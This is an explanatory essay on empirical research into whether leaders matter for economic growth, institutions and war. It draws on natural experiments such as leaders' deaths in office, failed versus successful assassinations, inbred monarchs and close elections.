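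One of his examples is the early Soviet government. Trotsky, its first foreign minister, had expected to issue some revolutionary proclamations and then close the ministry. By 1922 the government needed trade and recognition, and Lenin sent his foreign minister to a conference in Genoa and advised him to avoid big words. This is useful evidence because Lenin was in power throughout, and his conduct changed as the situation did.

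Bernadotte's career is some evidence that a country's interests can shape what its leader does. In 1810 the Swedes chose this French marshal as heir to their throne, and three years later he was leading troops against France. Sweden wanted Norway, and he got it. But he had also disliked Napoleon for years, so Sweden's interests may not fully explain his choice.

Pressure from rivals leaves many choices open. Peter III's peace with Prussia did Russia no great harm, because a strong state can survive an odd decision. Waltz himself said he was not offering a theory of each state's foreign policy, and later wrote that structures "shape and shove" without determining what states do. Rivalry has less influence on how a government treats its own people, though it may encourage economic reform. Communist governments in China, Vietnam and the Soviet Union all loosened state control of their economies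 between 1978 and 1987, under very different leaders.

### What the view predicts

If circumstances decide, an accidental change of ruler may alter ministers, slogans and dates, but it should have little effect on large outcomes. Economic growth should carry on much as before, and a war should continue or end according to the strength of the two sides.

If circumstances decide a country's course, each country should stay near its own trend whoever leads it. An average change close to zero across countries would not be enough to show this, because gains in some can cancel out losses in others.

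Researchers also have to choose the outcome and the period before they look at the results. Otherwise someone who believes that circumstances decide can dismiss any change as a detail, or say that the trend will return in the long run. If annual growth shifted by two percentage points for ten years, a country would be about a fifth richer or poorer than it would otherwise have been, which is too large a difference to count as a detail.

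## What happens when chance removes a leader

Jones and Olken's list of 1,108 post-war leaders of 130 countries makes it possible to test these two predictions about a ruler's sudden death.

Most of the leaders left office through elections, coups and other routes that the economy can influence, but 105 died in office. Jones and Olken set aside the 28 who were assassinated, since the same crisis that was damaging the economy may have led to the killing. Of the other 77, illness killed 65 and accidents killed 12. Heart disease accounted for 29 deaths, cancer for 12 and air crashes for eight. Harold Holt, the prime minister of Australia, drowned while skin-diving in 1967, and Don Stephen Senanayake, the prime minister of Sri Lanka, died in 1952 after his horse threw him.

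For 15 of the 77 leaders, there were not enough growth figures from before and after the death. Another five died so soon after a previous leader of the same country that the years studied around the two deaths overlapped. Excluding these 20 left 57 deaths.

The need for growth figures also kept some countries out altogether. The list of 77 includes Mao, Francisco Franco of Spain and Ayatollah Khomeini of Iran, but it leaves out some of the century's most powerful dictators who died in power, including Stalin, Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia and Kim Il-sung of North Korea.

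### What counts as an unusual change

For each death, Jones and Olken compared the country's average growth in income per head in the five years before and the five years after. They left out the year of the death to exclude the immediate confusion. They also allowed for each country's normal rate of growth and for years that were good or bad worldwide.

A change between the two averages does not by itself prove that the leader mattered, because growth varies anyway. In these countries the standard deviation of annual growth, a measure of spread, was about 6 percentage points. Five-year averages vary less, but the difference between two of them still has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points (the square root of 2 × 6² ÷ 5). In a typical country, then, average growth can easily rise or fall by nearly four points from one five-year period to the next by chance.

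The J statistic measures how far the changes around leaders' deaths exceed this ordinary noise:

J = the average, over all deaths, of (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ² ÷ T)

Here σ is the standard deviation of annual growth in the country, and T is the number of years in each period, five. Squaring makes a slump count as much as a boom. If leaders make no difference, J should be close to 1. Jones and Olken got 1.312, so the squared changes were 31 percent larger than chance would normally produce. A J at least this large would occur about 5.7 percent of the time if leaders made no difference.

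This calculation depends on assumptions about how growth fluctuates, such as that the errors follow a bell curve. Jones and Olken therefore added a rank test that doesn't need those assumptions. They ranked the change in growth around each leader's death among the changes around all other years in the same country, from 0 for the worst slump to 1 for the biggest improvement. If growth changes no differently around deaths than around other years, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average distance of 0.25 from the midpoint. If leaders matter, more ranks should fall near 0 and 1.

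Growth changed more than usual after leaders died, and chance would produce a result as strong only 1.7 percent of the time. The effect was modest, though, since that probability corresponds to growth changes ranking, on average, about 0.29 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale, instead of the 0.25 expected by chance. Many of the deaths must therefore have had no visible effect on growth, as Jones and Olken acknowledge.

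### How large the effect is

The same figures give an estimate of how much leaders differ. With J at 1.312, the variance of the changes was 1.312 × 14.4, or 18.9, which is 4.5 more than luck explains. Each change depends on both the leader who died and the successor. If their qualities are unrelated, each contributes half of the excess, or about 2.25, so the standard deviation of leader quality is about 1.5, the square root of 2.25.

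A leader one standard deviation above average in quality therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. (Jones and Olken calculate 1.47 from unrounded inputs.) Such a leader is better than roughly five out of six, and over ten years would make a country about 16 percent richer than an average leader would. "Quality" here means whatever about a leader affects growth, which could be skill, values, or a good choice of finance minister.

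The estimate depends on how alike successive leaders are. Jones and Olken assumed no resemblance. If successive leaders do resemble each other, their effects partly cancel out, and a J of 1.312 implies larger differences among leaders in general. The formula is θ² = (J − 1) × σ² ÷ (T × (1 − ρ)), where θ is the effect of one standard deviation of quality and ρ is the correlation between a leader and the next one.

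| Correlation between successive leaders (ρ) | Effect of one standard deviation of quality (θ) |
|---|---|
| −1 (each leader is the opposite of the last) | 1.1 points a year |
| 0 (no resemblance) | 1.5 points |
| 0.5 | 2.1 points |
| 0.75 | 3.0 points |

Jones and Olken call their figure a minimum because they think some positive correlation is more likely than none. That is fair, but we cannot tell from J alone which row is right.

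### Checks on the result

To check whether their method finds effects where there should be none, Jones and Olken repeated the analysis as if each leader had died five years earlier than he did, then six years earlier. J was 0.84 and 0.99, and neither result was unusual. This is good evidence that the method does not produce leader effects out of ordinary fluctuations.

Jones and Olken also tested whether economic data predicted the deaths. If leaders died more often in slumps, perhaps from strain, the timing of their deaths would not be random with respect to the economy. Neither growth nor changes in investment, consumption or the terms of trade predicted the deaths. Exchange rates were unusually steady in the year before a death, but that result came from a few enormous devaluations in other years and disappeared when Jones and Olken dropped those cases.

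Heart attacks and air crashes attract conspiracy theories (some people say that Sani Abacha, the Nigerian dictator who died in 1998, was poisoned), so the researchers repeated the analysis without heart attacks, and again without air crashes. They also left out each decade in turn, and used periods of three and seven years instead of five. The result broadly held.

The main weakness of this evidence is that a death might disturb growth for a year or two just because the government is in disarray, whoever takes over. To rule this out, Jones and Olken started the "after" period one year later, then two years later. J barely changed, at 1.27 and 1.31. The rank test weakened, however, and with a two-year delay, chance would produce a result as strong 17 percent of the time. The effect probably outlasts the transition, but the two tests do not fully agree on this.

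Changing the dates compared does not solve the problem when a leader's death changes more than who rules, as in Rwanda in 1994. Strictly, Jones and Olken measured the effect of losing a leader unexpectedly, which is close to, but not the same as, the effect of who leads.

### Growth rose as often as it fell

The average change in growth after a leader's death was −0.10 percentage points, which is close to zero. Growth improved greatly in some countries, as in Mozambique after President Samora Machel died in a plane crash in 1986, and worsened in others.

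The result shows that leaders differ in ways that affect growth. It does not show that any one of the 57 leaders was good or bad for his country, or that countries do better when long-serving rulers die. Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted whether growth rose or fell.

In the abstract of a December 2003 draft, Jones and Olken wrote that the death of an autocrat tended to bring a "substantial improvement" in growth. By July 2004 they had softened this to say that such deaths appeared to lead towards improvements, and they left the claim out of the 2005 abstract. In the text of the 2005 version, growth rises by 0.4 points a year on average after an autocrat dies and falls by 0.5 after a democratic leader dies, but the difference is not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that the size of the change, whether up or down, differs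 between autocracies and democracies.

### Inflation and war

Growth is a demanding test of a leader's influence, because harvests, world prices and millions of private decisions also affect it. Leaders probably have more influence over policy, so Jones and Olken also ran the rank test on several policy measures. The clearest result was for inflation, where chance would produce changes as large only 0.6 percent of the time. That result holds up after correcting for the four different outcomes tested. The broad money supply also shifted. In many of these countries the ruler could direct the central bank, so a new ruler could change its policy.

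There were only weak signs that the growth of government spending changed after leaders died, and there was no significant overall change in the growth of trade. Tariff data covered only 16 of the deaths, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that tariffs stayed the same.

War bears more directly on the disagreement between Byman and Pollack, who credit statesmen with starting and stopping wars, and Waltz, who credits pressure from other states. Jones and Olken measured conflict on a scale from 0 for none to 3 for a war that kills more than a thousand people a year. Conflict changed no more around the 55 leaders' deaths with usable data than it did at other times. The result was the same when they separated countries already fighting from those at peace, and when they looked only at internal conflicts.

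This is only weak evidence against the idea that changing the ruler commonly changes whether a country fights, because wars are rare and a few dozen deaths give very few chances to see one start or stop. Even a striking case like Peter III's peace with Prussia in 1762 would move the average in such a sample only slightly, too little to distinguish from chance.

### What 57 elderly leaders can show

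A sample of 57 is small for this question. Under the J test's assumptions, a 95 percent range for J runs from roughly 0.94 to 1.97, which means one standard deviation of leader quality could be worth anything from nothing to about 2.6 percentage points of growth a year. The best single estimate, 1.5 points, is therefore fairly imprecise.

Small samples also hide real effects. If the true effect were 1.5 points, the J test with 57 deaths would reach the usual 5 percent threshold only about 45 percent of the time. Researchers would need about 165 deaths to have an 80 percent chance. So when somebody divides these deaths by region, income or type of government, a subgroup of 15 or 20 leaders may well show no effect even though there is one. When a test is this weak, the estimates that do reach the threshold also tend to be too large, because only those that overestimate the effect by chance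 are large enough to pass.

The leaders who die in office are about eight years older than the typical leader in power. The two groups are broadly similar in the other ways that Jones and Olken measured, including region, income and type of government.

Age could distort the result in either direction, though it seems more likely to shrink the measured effect. An old ruler has often made his biggest decisions long before the five years that the study compares with the period after his death. A sick ruler may already have lost control to his successors. The study lists Deng Xiaoping as leader of China until he died of Parkinson's disease in 1997, but Jiang Zemin had headed the Communist Party since 1989, so Deng's death could change little. Cancer and Parkinson's give a government time to arrange the succession, and it will usually choose someone familiar. When Chiang Kai-shek died in Taiwan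 in 1975, power passed to his son.

An old ruler's successor may come from a different generation with different ideas, which would make the change larger than between two leaders of the same age. Jones and Olken's study cannot show what happens when a country loses a vigorous ruler of 45 in his second year. They could show only that leaders who had held office for at least two years mattered more than the full group. Among those 47 leaders, J rose to 1.39 and the rank result strengthened to 0.4 percent, as expected if new leaders need time to have an effect.

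Economists who later applied the same design to leaders as far back as 1875 again found that growth shifts after deaths in office, and they linked part of the difference to leaders' education. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) asked whether one can identify which particular leaders were good for growth. They estimated individual leaders' contributions with margins of error, and few were statistically distinguishable from zero. They concluded that a country's average growth while a leader was in office was largely useless as a guide to the leader's real contribution.

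Jones and Olken's figures can be used to estimate how much of a leader's growth record is luck. If a leader governs for ten years in a country where annual growth has a standard deviation of 6 points, luck alone gives the ten-year average a standard deviation of 1.9 points (6 ÷ √10). Differences between leaders have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Luck therefore accounts for more than 60 percent of the variance in such records, even if we know the country's normal growth exactly. If growth under this leader was 4 points above normal, the best estimate is that he was responsible for about 1.5 of them.

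Leaders can still matter on average, but these margins weaken the many arguments for strong rule that start from economic growth under one admired dictator.

### Assassins who missed

In 1865, after the murder of Abraham Lincoln, Benjamin Disraeli told the House of Commons that assassination "has never changed the history of the world". Jones and Olken had left assassinations out of their growth study because such killings tend to happen in troubled times. They were able to use them in a second study because trouble may explain why somebody throws a grenade at a president but not where the grenade lands. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, and killed bystanders.

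*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007; final version in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, 2009) compares assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Jones and Olken searched three American newspapers for attacks on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298, excluding coups and plots that the police uncovered beforehand. In 251 cases the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. Guns killed the leader about 30 percent of the time and explosives 7 percent.

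The method works only if the countries where the leader died were otherwise like the countries where he survived. Jones and Olken compared the two groups in the year before the attack on eight features:

- whether the country was a democracy, and whether that had recently changed;
- whether it was at war, and whether that had recently changed;
- the leader's age and time in office;
- the country's population, and its energy use per head, which stood in for income.

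Only population differed significantly between successful and failed attempts, and one such difference in eight comparisons is unsurprising. The eight variables together did not predict which attempts succeeded. However, when Jones and Olken replaced the yes-or-no measure of democracy with the full Polity scale, the level of democracy predicted success in some versions of the test. The main findings held when they controlled for it. They also controlled for the type of weapon and the number of attempts that year, both of which affect a leader's chances of survival.

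| What happened to the country | Where the attack killed the leader, compared with where it failed |
|---|---|
| Autocracies: a move to democracy by the following year | 13 percentage points more likely |
| Autocracies: being a democracy ten years later | 19 points more likely |
| Autocracies: later changes of ruler that followed the rules, over twenty years | 19 points more |
| A small conflict already under way intensified | 33 points more likely |
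| A war with over a thousand battle deaths continued | 25 points less likely |
| A new war began | No detectable difference |

Where assassins attacked democratic leaders, the country's institutions did not depend on whether the leader lived.

The 13 points may partly reflect how scholars assign the Polity scores. If they treat a new ruler as a sign of a new regime, a leader's death will look like a move toward democracy even if little has changed. Jones and Olken address this with their measure of lawful successions, which comes from a separate list of how each leader gained and lost power. It moved in the same direction. In autocracies whose ruler was assassinated, changes of ruler were still 21 points more likely to follow the rules 11 to 20 years later.

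These results come from a small number of countries. Not all 59 dead leaders were autocrats, but even if they had been, 13 points would amount to fewer than eight extra moves toward democracy in 130 years. Jones and Olken also set a low bar for democracy, counting any country with a Polity score above zero.

The results on war are weaker. Small conflicts appear to intensify after a leader is killed, but chance alone would produce a difference that large 5 percent of the time by one test and 13 percent by another. For the opposite effect in large wars, the figures are 8 and 13 percent, and the effect disappears in the data after 1945, when there were few such wars to study. These two borderline results are a poor basis for any rule about killing wartime leaders. As with natural deaths, there is no evidence that removing a ruler starts wars. The most famous counterexample, the assassination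 of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, is not in the data because he was heir to the Austrian throne and not yet its ruler.

### A killing, a failed attempt and no attempt

All these figures compare countries where an assassin succeeded with countries where one failed, not with countries where nobody tried. This matters because a failed attack has effects of its own. A dictator who survives a bomb may arrest the opposition, for example, which would create a difference between the two groups even if killing dictators has no effect.

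Suppose that a successful assassination raises the chance of a move toward democracy by 10 percentage points and a failed attempt lowers it by 3. These figures are invented, but the 13-point difference between them matches the study's. About three attempts in four fail, so the average attempt would raise the chance of democracy by only about a quarter of a point (a quarter of 10 minus three-quarters of 3). An assassination attempt meant to bring about democracy would therefore be a large gamble with almost no expected gain.

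Jones and Olken tried to separate the effects of killings from those of failed attempts. They used conditions in each country to estimate how likely an attack was in each year, then compared years with and without attacks among countries at similar risk. Most of the change came from the killings. Failed attempts slightly reduced the chance of a move toward democracy. On average, attempts made institutions less stable without pushing them far in either direction. Jones and Olken rightly call this part of their work more speculative, because luck does not determine which years have attacks, and the countries may differ in ways nobody recorded.

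In *The Role of Civil Wars and Elections in Inducing Political Assassinations*, Perliger (2017) found that elections tended to encourage assassinations between 1946 and 2013, especially in polarized societies and countries without liberal institutions, while civil wars had a more limited effect. An election in a divided country can also change its government or constitution directly, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute some of the election's effects to the assassination. Yammarino, who studies leadership at Binghamton University, similarly argues that divisions within a country can build up until somebody attacks the leader, and that what follows depends on corruption, civil liberties and the rule of law, among other things.

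The comparison of hits and misses avoids this problem, but it covers only countries where someone attacked the leader. Those countries are more often autocracies, and many are in crisis. Replacing a ruler in a calm country may have smaller or larger effects, which the study cannot measure.

How a country chooses its next ruler also matters. Political scientists measured the unrest, instability and civil war that followed every assassination of a head of state between 1952 and 1997, and found that the effect on instability was greatest where succession had no fixed rules. They did not compare these cases with failed attempts, so some of the turmoil may have happened anyway. Their result fits with Jones and Olken's better than it first appears to, because a country with no rules for replacing a dictator can have riots in the year after he dies and still have a succession law ten years later.

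## Whether leaders matter more where little restrains them

In Jones and Olken's study of assassinations, a country's institutions depended on whether an autocrat survived, but not on whether a democratic leader did. This fits a view between Carlyle's and Marx's, that individuals matter a great deal in some settings and little in others. The best-known source of this view is the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920).

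Weber thought that people may obey an office and its written rules, custom, or a particular person who they believe has exceptional gifts. He called the last of these charismatic authority. On Jones and Olken's reading, he thought that an individual could have a large effect only where neither a bureaucracy nor custom stood in the way. Weber thought that even a king could be blocked, and one of his examples was Frederick the Great, whose decrees against serfdom came to nothing because his officials treated them as an amateur's passing ideas.

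The economist Raaj Sah made a related argument in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991). Everyone makes mistakes, and in a centralised society a few people's mistakes affect everybody. Sah concluded that centralised societies should have both better and worse rulers than decentralised ones, because other people's decisions don't offset the ruler's good or bad judgement.

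Suppose people differ in judgement, so that a country's annual growth would depend on which of them was in charge, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between leaders. If nine people share the decisions equally and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel out and the standard deviation falls to 3 ÷ √9, or 1 point.

| Who decides | Standard deviation of the effect on growth | Chance of growth at least 3 points above normal | Chance of growth at least 3 points below normal |
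|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3.0 points | 16% | 16% |
| Nine people with independent errors | 1.0 point | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Nine people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 2.2 points | 9% | 9% |

The last row matters for one-party states. Committee members who rose through the same party and read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes, so the committee protects against those mistakes much less than its size suggests.

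In this example, concentrating power makes very good and very bad results equally more likely and leaves the average unchanged. When a decision has a right answer, however, concentrating power makes the average result worse. A grain quota can be too high or too low, and either error does harm. If the harm grows with the square of the error, one person setting the quota does nine times as much harm on average as nine independent people who average their judgments, with no exceptionally good results to offset it.

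### Deaths of autocrats and democrats

If Weber and Sah are right, growth should change more after an autocrat dies than after a democratic leader dies. Jones and Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office of illness or in an accident, and had Polity ratings for 51 of them. They counted the 29 with a score of zero or less as autocrats and the other 22 as democrats.

For the autocrats, J was 1.621, so the squared changes in growth were 62 percent larger than ordinary fluctuations would produce. Chance would give a figure that high about 2 percent of the time. A J of 1.621 implies that a one standard deviation increase in leader quality raises growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year, compared with 1.5 for all leaders together. The result held when Jones and Olken skipped the first one or two years after the death, so brief confusion is unlikely to explain it. Inflation also changed after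 the deaths of autocrats but not of democrats. For the democrats, J was exactly 1.000, the value expected if leaders made no difference to growth.

Jones and Olken then divided the autocrats by whether their countries had political parties. In the nine cases without parties, growth changed far more than usual, a result that chance would produce about once in a thousand times. In the 15 cases with parties, they detected no effect. They found a similar contrast between autocracies without a legislature and those with one.

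The poorest countries were an exception. Eleven of the 15 leaders there were autocrats, but growth changed no more than usual when these 15 died. Jones and Olken suggest that rulers of very weak states may be unable to do much good or harm. A ruler with no working tax office or civil service may have little power even if nothing restrains him, which is close to Spencer's point that a ruler depends on the resources he inherits.

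These comparisons are weaker than they look because the groups are small. With 22 deaths, a 95 percent range for the democrats' J is about 0.6 to 2.0, which includes the autocrats' 1.62. If leaders mattered equally in both kinds of country, the autocrats' J would exceed the democrats' by this much about 12 percent of the time by chance. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that autocrats affect growth, but only weak evidence that democratic leaders affect it less.

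The division by parties is based on nine deaths in one group and 15 in the other, and it counts a party as a constraint even if the party could not resist its leader. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, did not stop Mao from launching the Great Leap Forward in 1958.

Democracies differ from autocracies in more than the constraints they place on leaders. Elections may pick leaders who resemble each other, and they let voters remove a bad leader after a few years. Either could shrink the measured effect of leaders in democracies, even if a prime minister had as much freedom to act as a military ruler.

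### Inbred kings

A ruler's death determines when he leaves, but not who replaces him. In hereditary monarchies the choice of successor was closer to random, because the crown usually passed to the eldest son, however able he was. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, *Econometrica*, 2025) uses this succession rule to study 13 European states from the 10th to the 18th century.

European royals married relatives for centuries, which damaged some of their children's minds. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 percent for a child of first cousins, 12.5 percent for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 percent for a child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, had a coefficient of 25.4 percent. His parents were uncle and niece, and earlier marriages within the family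 raised the figure further. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight.

The families did not know that marriages between relatives were harmful, and some people took them as a sign of a pure bloodline. Biologists learned to measure inbreeding only in the 1920s. An heir's degree of inbreeding was therefore close to random with respect to how the state later fared.

Ottinger and Voigtländer took their measure of rulers' ability from Frederick Adams Woods, a lecturer in biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1913, Woods used histories and reference books to grade monarchs' intellects and the condition of their states as good, poor or in between. His grades cover 339 reigns, 238 of which also have figures for inbreeding.

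Woods's grades alone cannot settle the question, because a historian who knows that a reign went well may decide that the king was clever. An instrumental variable is a way round this. It is something that affects the suspected cause (here, ability) and has no other connection with the outcome. Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding as their instrument, and the calculation has three steps:

- Measure how much inbreeding lowers ability. In the reigns with data on territory, one standard deviation more inbreeding lowered the ability grade by 0.29 standard deviations.
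- Measure how much inbreeding changes the outcome. One standard deviation more inbreeding reduced the state's territory by about 4.7 percent over the reign.
- Divide the second figure by the first. If inbreeding harmed the state only by lowering the ruler's ability, one standard deviation more ability added about 16 percent to the territory (0.047 ÷ 0.29).

The same method gives a gain of about 14 percent in the state's urban population and 0.8 standard deviations in Woods's overall grade for the state. The territory and urban population figures are more convincing because they do not depend on a historian's opinion of the reign. Woods's prejudices would also have worked against the finding, since he believed in hereditary superiority and thought that marriages between royal families produced abler rulers.

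The method fails if inbreeding was connected with a state's fortunes other than through the ruler's ability. For example, a dynasty in trouble might have married its heir to a cousin to secure an alliance, and their child might then have inherited both a weak state and poor mental ability. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore distinguished inbreeding due to the parents' own relationship from "hidden" inbreeding due to marriages in earlier generations. When they used the hidden part, their estimates were similar or larger. They also found no sign that inbreeding affected states through rulers' height, strength, lifespan or number of children.

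These answers to the obvious objections are good, but the estimates measure only a limited kind of success, because gaining land and towns is not the same as governing well. On average, able monarchs did not make the towns they already had grow faster, and they gained town-dwellers mainly by taking territory. They fought fewer foreign wars than less able monarchs and won more of their battles.

To test Weber's idea, Ottinger and Voigtländer rated the constraints on each monarch, year by year, from 1 (none) to 7, following the method of the Polity index. In England the rating fell from 5 to 1 when Charles I dissolved Parliament in 1629 and began to rule without it. A ruler counted as constrained if the average rating five to ten years before the reign was above 4. Using earlier years reduces the risk that a weak king caused the constraints himself.

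Among unconstrained rulers, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability added about 14 percent to a state's territory and 16 percent to its urban population. Among constrained rulers, the estimates were slightly negative and not statistically significant. Results were similar when Ottinger and Voigtländer measured constraints by the frequency of parliamentary meetings instead of their own rating. In England, they found that a king's ability was correlated with the state's success before 1600 but not afterwards.

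The estimates for constrained rulers are less reliable than the main result. Inbreeding predicts ability well across all 238 reigns, but Ottinger and Voigtländer acknowledge that it is a weak instrument for separating constrained rulers from the rest. Taken literally, their figures also imply that when parliament was strong, more inbred kings gained more land than less inbred ones, which is hard to explain. When they compared ability grades with the growth of town populations without the instrument, ability mattered about as much under constraint as without it. The results for territory support Weber more consistently than the results for towns.

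Constraints were not a lottery either. Strong parliaments grew up mainly in north-western Europe after the 16th century, where much else was changing too.

### Shuffling the leaders

Both of these designs use only a small share of rulers. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) proposed a test called RIFLE (randomization inference for leader effects), which uses every leader, regardless of why they left office. It checks whether changes in growth line up with changes of leader more closely than they would if the same leaders had served in a random order.

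In their simplest case, leader A governs for two years, with growth of 5 percent and 4 percent, and leader B governs for the third, with growth of 1 percent. The leaders' average growth rates explain 94 percent of the variation, because A's two years were alike. If the order of the leaders is shuffled so that B governs first, A's years are 4 percent and 1 percent, and the averages explain only 48 percent.

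The true order fits better, as we would expect if A and B really differed. But with only two possible orders, the true one would fit better half the time by luck, so the test needs many countries and many leaders to be informative. A good fit alone also proves nothing, since even the false order in this example "explained" nearly half the variation.

Berry and Fowler shuffle the leaders within every country a thousand times, keeping each leader's years together, and count how often a shuffled order fits better than the real one. Keeping the years together matters because growth often stays high or low for several years running, and scattering each leader's years at random would make such runs look like the work of leaders. A country where every leader served for the same length of time adds no information, because shuffling the names does not change the periods.

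Berry and Fowler shuffled the order of leaders a thousand times, and only three of the shuffles fitted economic data from 1876 to 2010 better than the real order. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, almost the same as Jones and Olken's figure.

| Countries | Number | Chance of a result this strong if leaders made no difference | Effect of one standard deviation of leader quality |
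|---|---|---|---|
| Always autocracies | 29 | 5.3% | about 2 points a year |
| Changed between autocracy and democracy | 89 | 0.6% | about 1.5 points |
| Always democracies | 35 | 50.6% | none detected |

This agrees with Jones and Olken's finding for autocracies and democracies, though the two studies cover some of the same leaders and years. It also shows that leader effects are not limited to permanent autocracies.

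RIFLE handles the disruption that follows a change of government better than the study of deaths does. Each leader has one such bad start, which makes leaders look more alike and so biases RIFLE towards finding no effect.

Countries tend to change leaders in slumps, which could make growth differ between leaders even if leaders had no effect. RIFLE is more exposed to this problem. Berry and Fowler found that the tendency is weak. A year of growth one standard deviation better than usual reduced the chance of a change of leader from about 19 percent to about 17 percent. When they simulated data with that pattern and no leader effects, their test wrongly detected leader effects 5.5 percent of the time, close to the intended 5 percent.

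Berry and Fowler point out that the result for democracies has two possible explanations. Constraints may stop leaders from affecting growth, or elections may keep choosing people of similar ability. In the second case, a very unusual leader might matter a great deal even in a democracy.

### Why autocrats do not stand out

In a World Bank paper that tried to identify the best and worst leaders for growth, Easterly and Pennings found that leaders of non-democratic countries were no more likely than democratic ones to have a statistically significant effect, whereas one might expect to find autocrats at both ends of the list if they matter more.

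Easterly and Pennings adapted a method for rating schoolteachers. A teacher whose pupils do well in one year may be good, or may have had an easy class, so researchers move each teacher's average score part of the way towards the typical teacher's. They move it further when there are fewer pupils to judge by. In Easterly and Pennings' version, the leader is the teacher and annual growth is the test scores. They first remove global and regional booms and slumps. Then they subtract part of the growth that the country achieved under its other leaders, since a country may grow quickly whoever governs it. Finally, they shrink what remains towards zero.

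The shrinking is severe. Easterly and Pennings tested different methods on simulated countries in which they knew each leader's true effect. Using a leader's average growth in office as the estimate was typically off by 3.2 points a year. Assuming that all leaders were identical was off by only 1.5 points, so ignoring the growth record was more accurate than taking it at face value. The best method was still off by 1.3 points.

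Of about 650 leaders who had governed for at least three years, only about 45 had an effect that Easterly and Pennings could distinguish from zero. Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, had the largest positive effect. Raoul Cédras, a general who overthrew Haiti's elected president, had the most significant negative one. Foreign governments responded to his coup with sanctions that crippled the economy, and the estimate for Cédras includes their effect because the method counts other people's responses to a leader as part of the leader's contribution.

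Their finding about autocrats, which seems to contradict the other studies, is mostly a consequence of noise. Growth in autocracies swings much more from year to year, partly because of wars, commodity prices and poor statistics. These swings make a leader's effect harder to detect, even if it is larger. The table uses invented figures to show this, and leaves out differences between countries to keep the arithmetic simple.

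| | Autocracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of leaders' true effects | 2 points | 1 point |
| Standard deviation of luck in one year | 7 points | 3 points |
| Standard deviation of luck in a ten-year average | 2.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Share of a leader's unusual growth to credit to the leader | 45% | 53% |
| Share of leaders who would be statistically significant | 3% | 6% |

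Leaders matter twice as much in this autocracy, but half as many of them are counted as significant. The number of significant leaders is therefore a poor guide to whether leaders matter more in one kind of regime than in another.

Long rule also makes it hard to separate a leader's effect on growth from the country's normal growth. Paul Biya of Cameroon and Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe each governed for about two-thirds of the years with data for their countries, which leaves few years under anyone else to show how those countries would normally have grown. This affects autocracies most, because few elected leaders last that long.

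Easterly and Pennings estimate that the quality of leaders varies more in autocracies, as Jones and Olken did. Berry and Fowler write that Easterly and Pennings found at least as much variation in democracies, but the 2020 paper does not support this. In the 2025 journal version, Easterly and Pennings are more cautious about individual leaders, writing that non-democratic leaders are "not much more likely" to stand out.

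The studies also use different cutoffs to separate democracies from autocracies. Jones and Olken used a Polity score of zero, while Easterly and Pennings counted a country as an established democracy only if its average score was above 7.5, which puts many countries that changed regime in the same group as the autocracies.

Unrestrained leaders probably do differ more in their effect on growth, but growth figures rarely show which of them are good. Most of the disagreement comes from treating these two questions as one.

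Unreliable official figures are a problem for all the studies of modern growth. Easterly and Pennings cite research that compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night and found that autocracies exaggerate their growth. If a new ruler exaggerates more or less than the last one, measured growth will change even if actual growth does not. Some of the apparent effect of autocrats on growth may therefore come from changes in reporting.

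### Whether one-man rule is worse on average

A wider spread of results would be easier to accept if good rulers made up for bad ones. Jones and Olken raise this possibility, writing that democratic institutions might have prevented the disastrous policies of Mugabe or of Samora Machel in Mozambique, but might also have held back Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore or Deng Xiaoping in China.

In *How Often Do Dictators Have Positive Economic Effects?* (2020), Stephanie Rizio and Ahmed Skali tested how common such successes were from 1858 to 2010. They found autocrats with unusually high growth only about as often as chance would predict, but autocrats with unusually low growth more often than that. Growth had usually been high already when the apparently successful autocrats arrived, so they seem largely to have inherited their success. Searching growth records for patterns has the weaknesses that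 Easterly and Pennings describe, but luck does not easily explain the imbalance, because it should produce as many apparent successes as failures.

In *The Personalist Penalty* (2025), Christopher Blattman, Scott Gehlbach and Zeyang Yu found that personalist regimes grew more slowly, while autocracies with stronger institutions grew about as fast as democracies. This suggests that the economic harm researchers often attribute to autocracy comes mainly from one-man rule.

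This result comes from comparing regimes, not from a natural experiment, so the cause could run the other way. A strongman may find it easier to take personal control of a country whose economy and institutions are already failing. But the result is in the direction one would expect if many of a ruler's decisions resemble the grain quota, where a mistake either way does harm and nobody can correct it.

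## Whether the winner of a close election changes policy

When an elected president or prime minister dies in office, a colleague from the same party usually takes over, so a study of such deaths often compares a leader with a similar replacement. An election offers a sharper contrast, between the winner and an opponent who campaigned on different policies.

Places that elect one party differ from places that elect another. Massachusetts sends more Democrats to Congress than Alabama. If its representatives vote more liberally, the reason could be their party or the state they represent.

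### Races that could have gone either way

Economists avoid this problem by studying nearly tied races. They record the margin in each race, for example the Democrat's share of the vote minus the Republican's, and plot a later outcome against it. Most characteristics of a district change gradually with the margin. A district that a Democrat won by ten points is only slightly more liberal than one that a Democrat won by nine. But at a margin of zero, one extra vote decides who wins the seat. If the outcome jumps at zero and nothing else does, the jump is the effect of who won.

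In its simplest form, the calculation fits this equation:

outcome = a + b × margin + c × (margin × W) + γ × W

W is 1 if the Democrat won and 0 if the Republican did. The terms b and c let the outcome rise or fall at different rates on the two sides of zero, and γ is the size of the jump. Researchers have to decide which races are close enough to include. A narrow window makes the two sides more alike but leaves fewer races, so the estimate is less precise.

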